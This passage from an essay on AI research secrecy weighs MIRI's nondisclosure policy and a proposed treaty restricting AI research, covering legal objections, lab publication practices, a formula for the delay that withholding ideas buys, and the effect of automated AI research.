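The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, certain nuclear information is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, and stays secret unless officials release it. MIRI had applied a similar default to its own results in 2018. It also wanted the details of the international body's tests of new AI models to stay secret unless the body's director thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

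The main weakness of voluntary secrecy is that any other group with the same idea can publish it, and a law would fix this. It would also cover companies that never publish their best methods but use them to build stronger models. MIRI's rule had no effect on such companies, which do far more than MIRI to advance AI.

### Objections to restricting research by law

Restrictions on research would be hardest to enforce against small groups working in private. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. They still expect research to slow down a great deal, which is plausible because most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret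 project, but they admit that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be harder to find. Limits on chips wouldn't stop those people either, so the restrictions on research matter most in their case.

Inspectors would allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of restricted research. This check would catch a company that tried to use a secret idea in a monitored facility, but not someone who was saving it for later.

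Some governments may also refuse to join. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a treaty would need strict monitoring and enforcement. The November draft would let members impose sanctions on a country building superintelligence and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

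Officials would also have to decide which research leads towards superintelligence before anyone could know. MIRI had chosen secrecy by default in 2018 because it thought nobody could reliably make that kind of judgement. A member of the drafting team admitted in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of the article on research. One critic warned that company lawyers would look for loopholes in any wording. Cautious academics would probably avoid any work that might be restricted, so a vague rule might restrain them more than the companies.

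In the United States the rules might also be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms as speech, but not a model's trained weights. They describe classifying AI research as a classic "prior restraint", a government block on speech before it is heard, which American courts seldom allow. In the 1990s a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, successfully sued the government after it told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish his encryption code. The courts have never settled whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to print how the hydrogen bomb works might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

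Even under a lawful system, a government that interviews AI researchers and monitors their jobs could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence if a private company built one. That reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would lose some of their freedom for little benefit.

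Finally, the restrictions could slow the research that is supposed to make them unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success, among other conditions. But alignment methods can also improve capabilities. RLHF did, and an official might well have prohibited it. Safety researchers could study existing models, but they would need an exemption to do large amounts of further training. One commenter expected the classified parts of AI safety to be about as hard to get into as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

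Supporters of the agreement can answer that safety researchers would have much more time. Suppose they have five years to work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence without an agreement, and twenty years with one. Even if the rules halved the speed of their research, they would achieve twice as much in that time. But if the agreement collapsed after eight years, they would have achieved less than without it. The argument therefore depends on the agreement lasting, which its drafters don't claim they can guarantee.

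### Why the leading laboratories publish less

The leading laboratories were already publishing less without any law requiring it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish from about 2022, when they began to sell products and compete more intensely. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that researchers there still had room for work with no commercial use even as the business grew. He thought such work would be harder to pursue now.

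The companies had given safety reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open as early as 2016, and Anthropic said it weighed each release against the risk of speeding up AI. But competition alone would explain why companies hide their training methods, so their secrecy is weak evidence of their motives.

A company worried only about acceleration would have little reason to hide findings about the dangers of AI, unless they also explained how to build better systems. Yet a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher said the company also set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Concern for the company's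 reputation explains this better than fear of acceleration does. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and concerns one company, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

The former employee added that the reviews affected which projects people chose, because nobody wanted to spend months on a paper that might never come out. Soares had argued that secrecy would let MIRI's researchers think more freely, which may have been true for people who had accepted that their work would stay private. But an unpredictable review can have the opposite effect at a company where researchers still hope to publish.

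Many safety researchers outside the companies don't publish formally either, and again danger is rarely the reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that he had asked such researchers why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, now head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier was like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months.

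These researchers often post their results publicly online instead. But Transformer reports complaints that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they have little contact with the academics who developed them. Isolation did similar damage at MIRI, where Kwa's team missed criticism available outside the group. Isolation can therefore cause many of the same problems as secrecy, even in a field that shares its results openly.

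### How much time withholding an idea buys

The time that secrecy buys depends on how large the withheld idea is and how fast the rest of the field is moving. Suppose an idea cuts the computing power needed to train a model by a share *s*, while other algorithmic progress makes training *g* times as efficient each year. The idea is then worth

*t* = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

months of progress. For an idea that saves 10%, *s* is 0.1. If *g* is 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the idea is worth about 1.2 months.

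The true rate may be higher. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match an existing AI capability. The table includes the 60× rate and, for comparison, a rate of 6×. The last column shows how long it would take until one chip could do a job that now needs 16.

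| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of an idea that saves 10% | Time until one chip replaces 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 0.7 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.3 months | 8 months |

The rate of 60 may not apply to the most advanced systems, because matching an ability that somebody has already demonstrated is usually easier than creating a new one. The figure is better evidence of how soon smaller groups could build today's strongest models than of when the leading companies will reach AGI. If it is even roughly right, MIRI's proposed limits on chips would fail within months unless governments also stopped almost all of the research.

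The results in the middle column are probably too high. They assume that every developer would adopt the idea immediately, that its saving would add fully to all other improvements, and that progress comes only from better algorithms. Developers also buy more chips, and if they tripled their computing power each year while algorithms improved threefold, the idea would be worth only 0.6 months.

The calculation also holds only if nobody else finds the idea before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 if MIRI published the idea in 2026, but MIRI withholds it and another group discovers it in 2028. Developers work with slightly worse methods for two years but catch up as soon as they get the idea, so AGI still arrives around 2030. Withholding an idea delays AGI substantially only if the idea is still undiscovered when AGI is close, or if its absence slows other discoveries in the meantime.

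If the compute needed falls threefold each year, an idea as important as the transformer, which cuts it by a factor of 7.2, is worth 1.8 years of progress. That is almost as much as 19 separate ideas that each save 10%. Nearly all of the benefit of withholding research therefore comes from the few ideas that save the most compute.

A company that uses an idea but withholds it gains a lead over its rivals, but such leads appear to be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That gap reflects every American advantage, including chips and money, so secrecy about methods can account for only part of it. Similarly, if open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the closed laboratories' whole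 lead would equal only three or four ideas that each cut computing needs by 10%.

Withholding a typical small idea delays AI capabilities so briefly that even a modest benefit to safety would justify publishing it, unless alignment researchers are very close to a solution.

### When AI does AI research

AI systems may soon find such ideas themselves. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code, and laboratories have since reported that their models do a growing share of AI research. Scher and colleagues also cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033, and fear a feedback loop in which AI systems doing the research produce vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years.

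That would be close to the fast takeoff that motivated the original case for secrecy. A company with thousands of AI researchers could read every alignment paper, test each one for useful tricks and build the results into its next model within days. MIRI had assumed that an insight might take five or ten years to affect capabilities, and automated research could make that delay much shorter. On this reading, alignment researchers should be more careful about what they publish than in 2018.

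The same development also makes secrecy less effective. If a company's systems can generate and test thousands of ideas, they will probably soon rediscover a withheld one. The company would then gain little from reading MIRI's papers, and secrecy would mainly hurt independent alignment researchers. AI might speed up alignment research too, and then published results would help more people and machines work on the problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this, because early AGI systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly or may not be trustworthy enough for the job.

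The laboratories' reports are not enough to determine which effect is larger, because writing code is different from having a new idea and the companies are assessing their own systems. A direct test would be to give AI researchers a problem that a closed group has solved but not published, and measure how long they take to find the answer. If they needed only a few weeks, withholding similar results would delay others very little. If they failed repeatedly but used the answer quickly once they saw it, MIRI's original fear would look much more reasonable.
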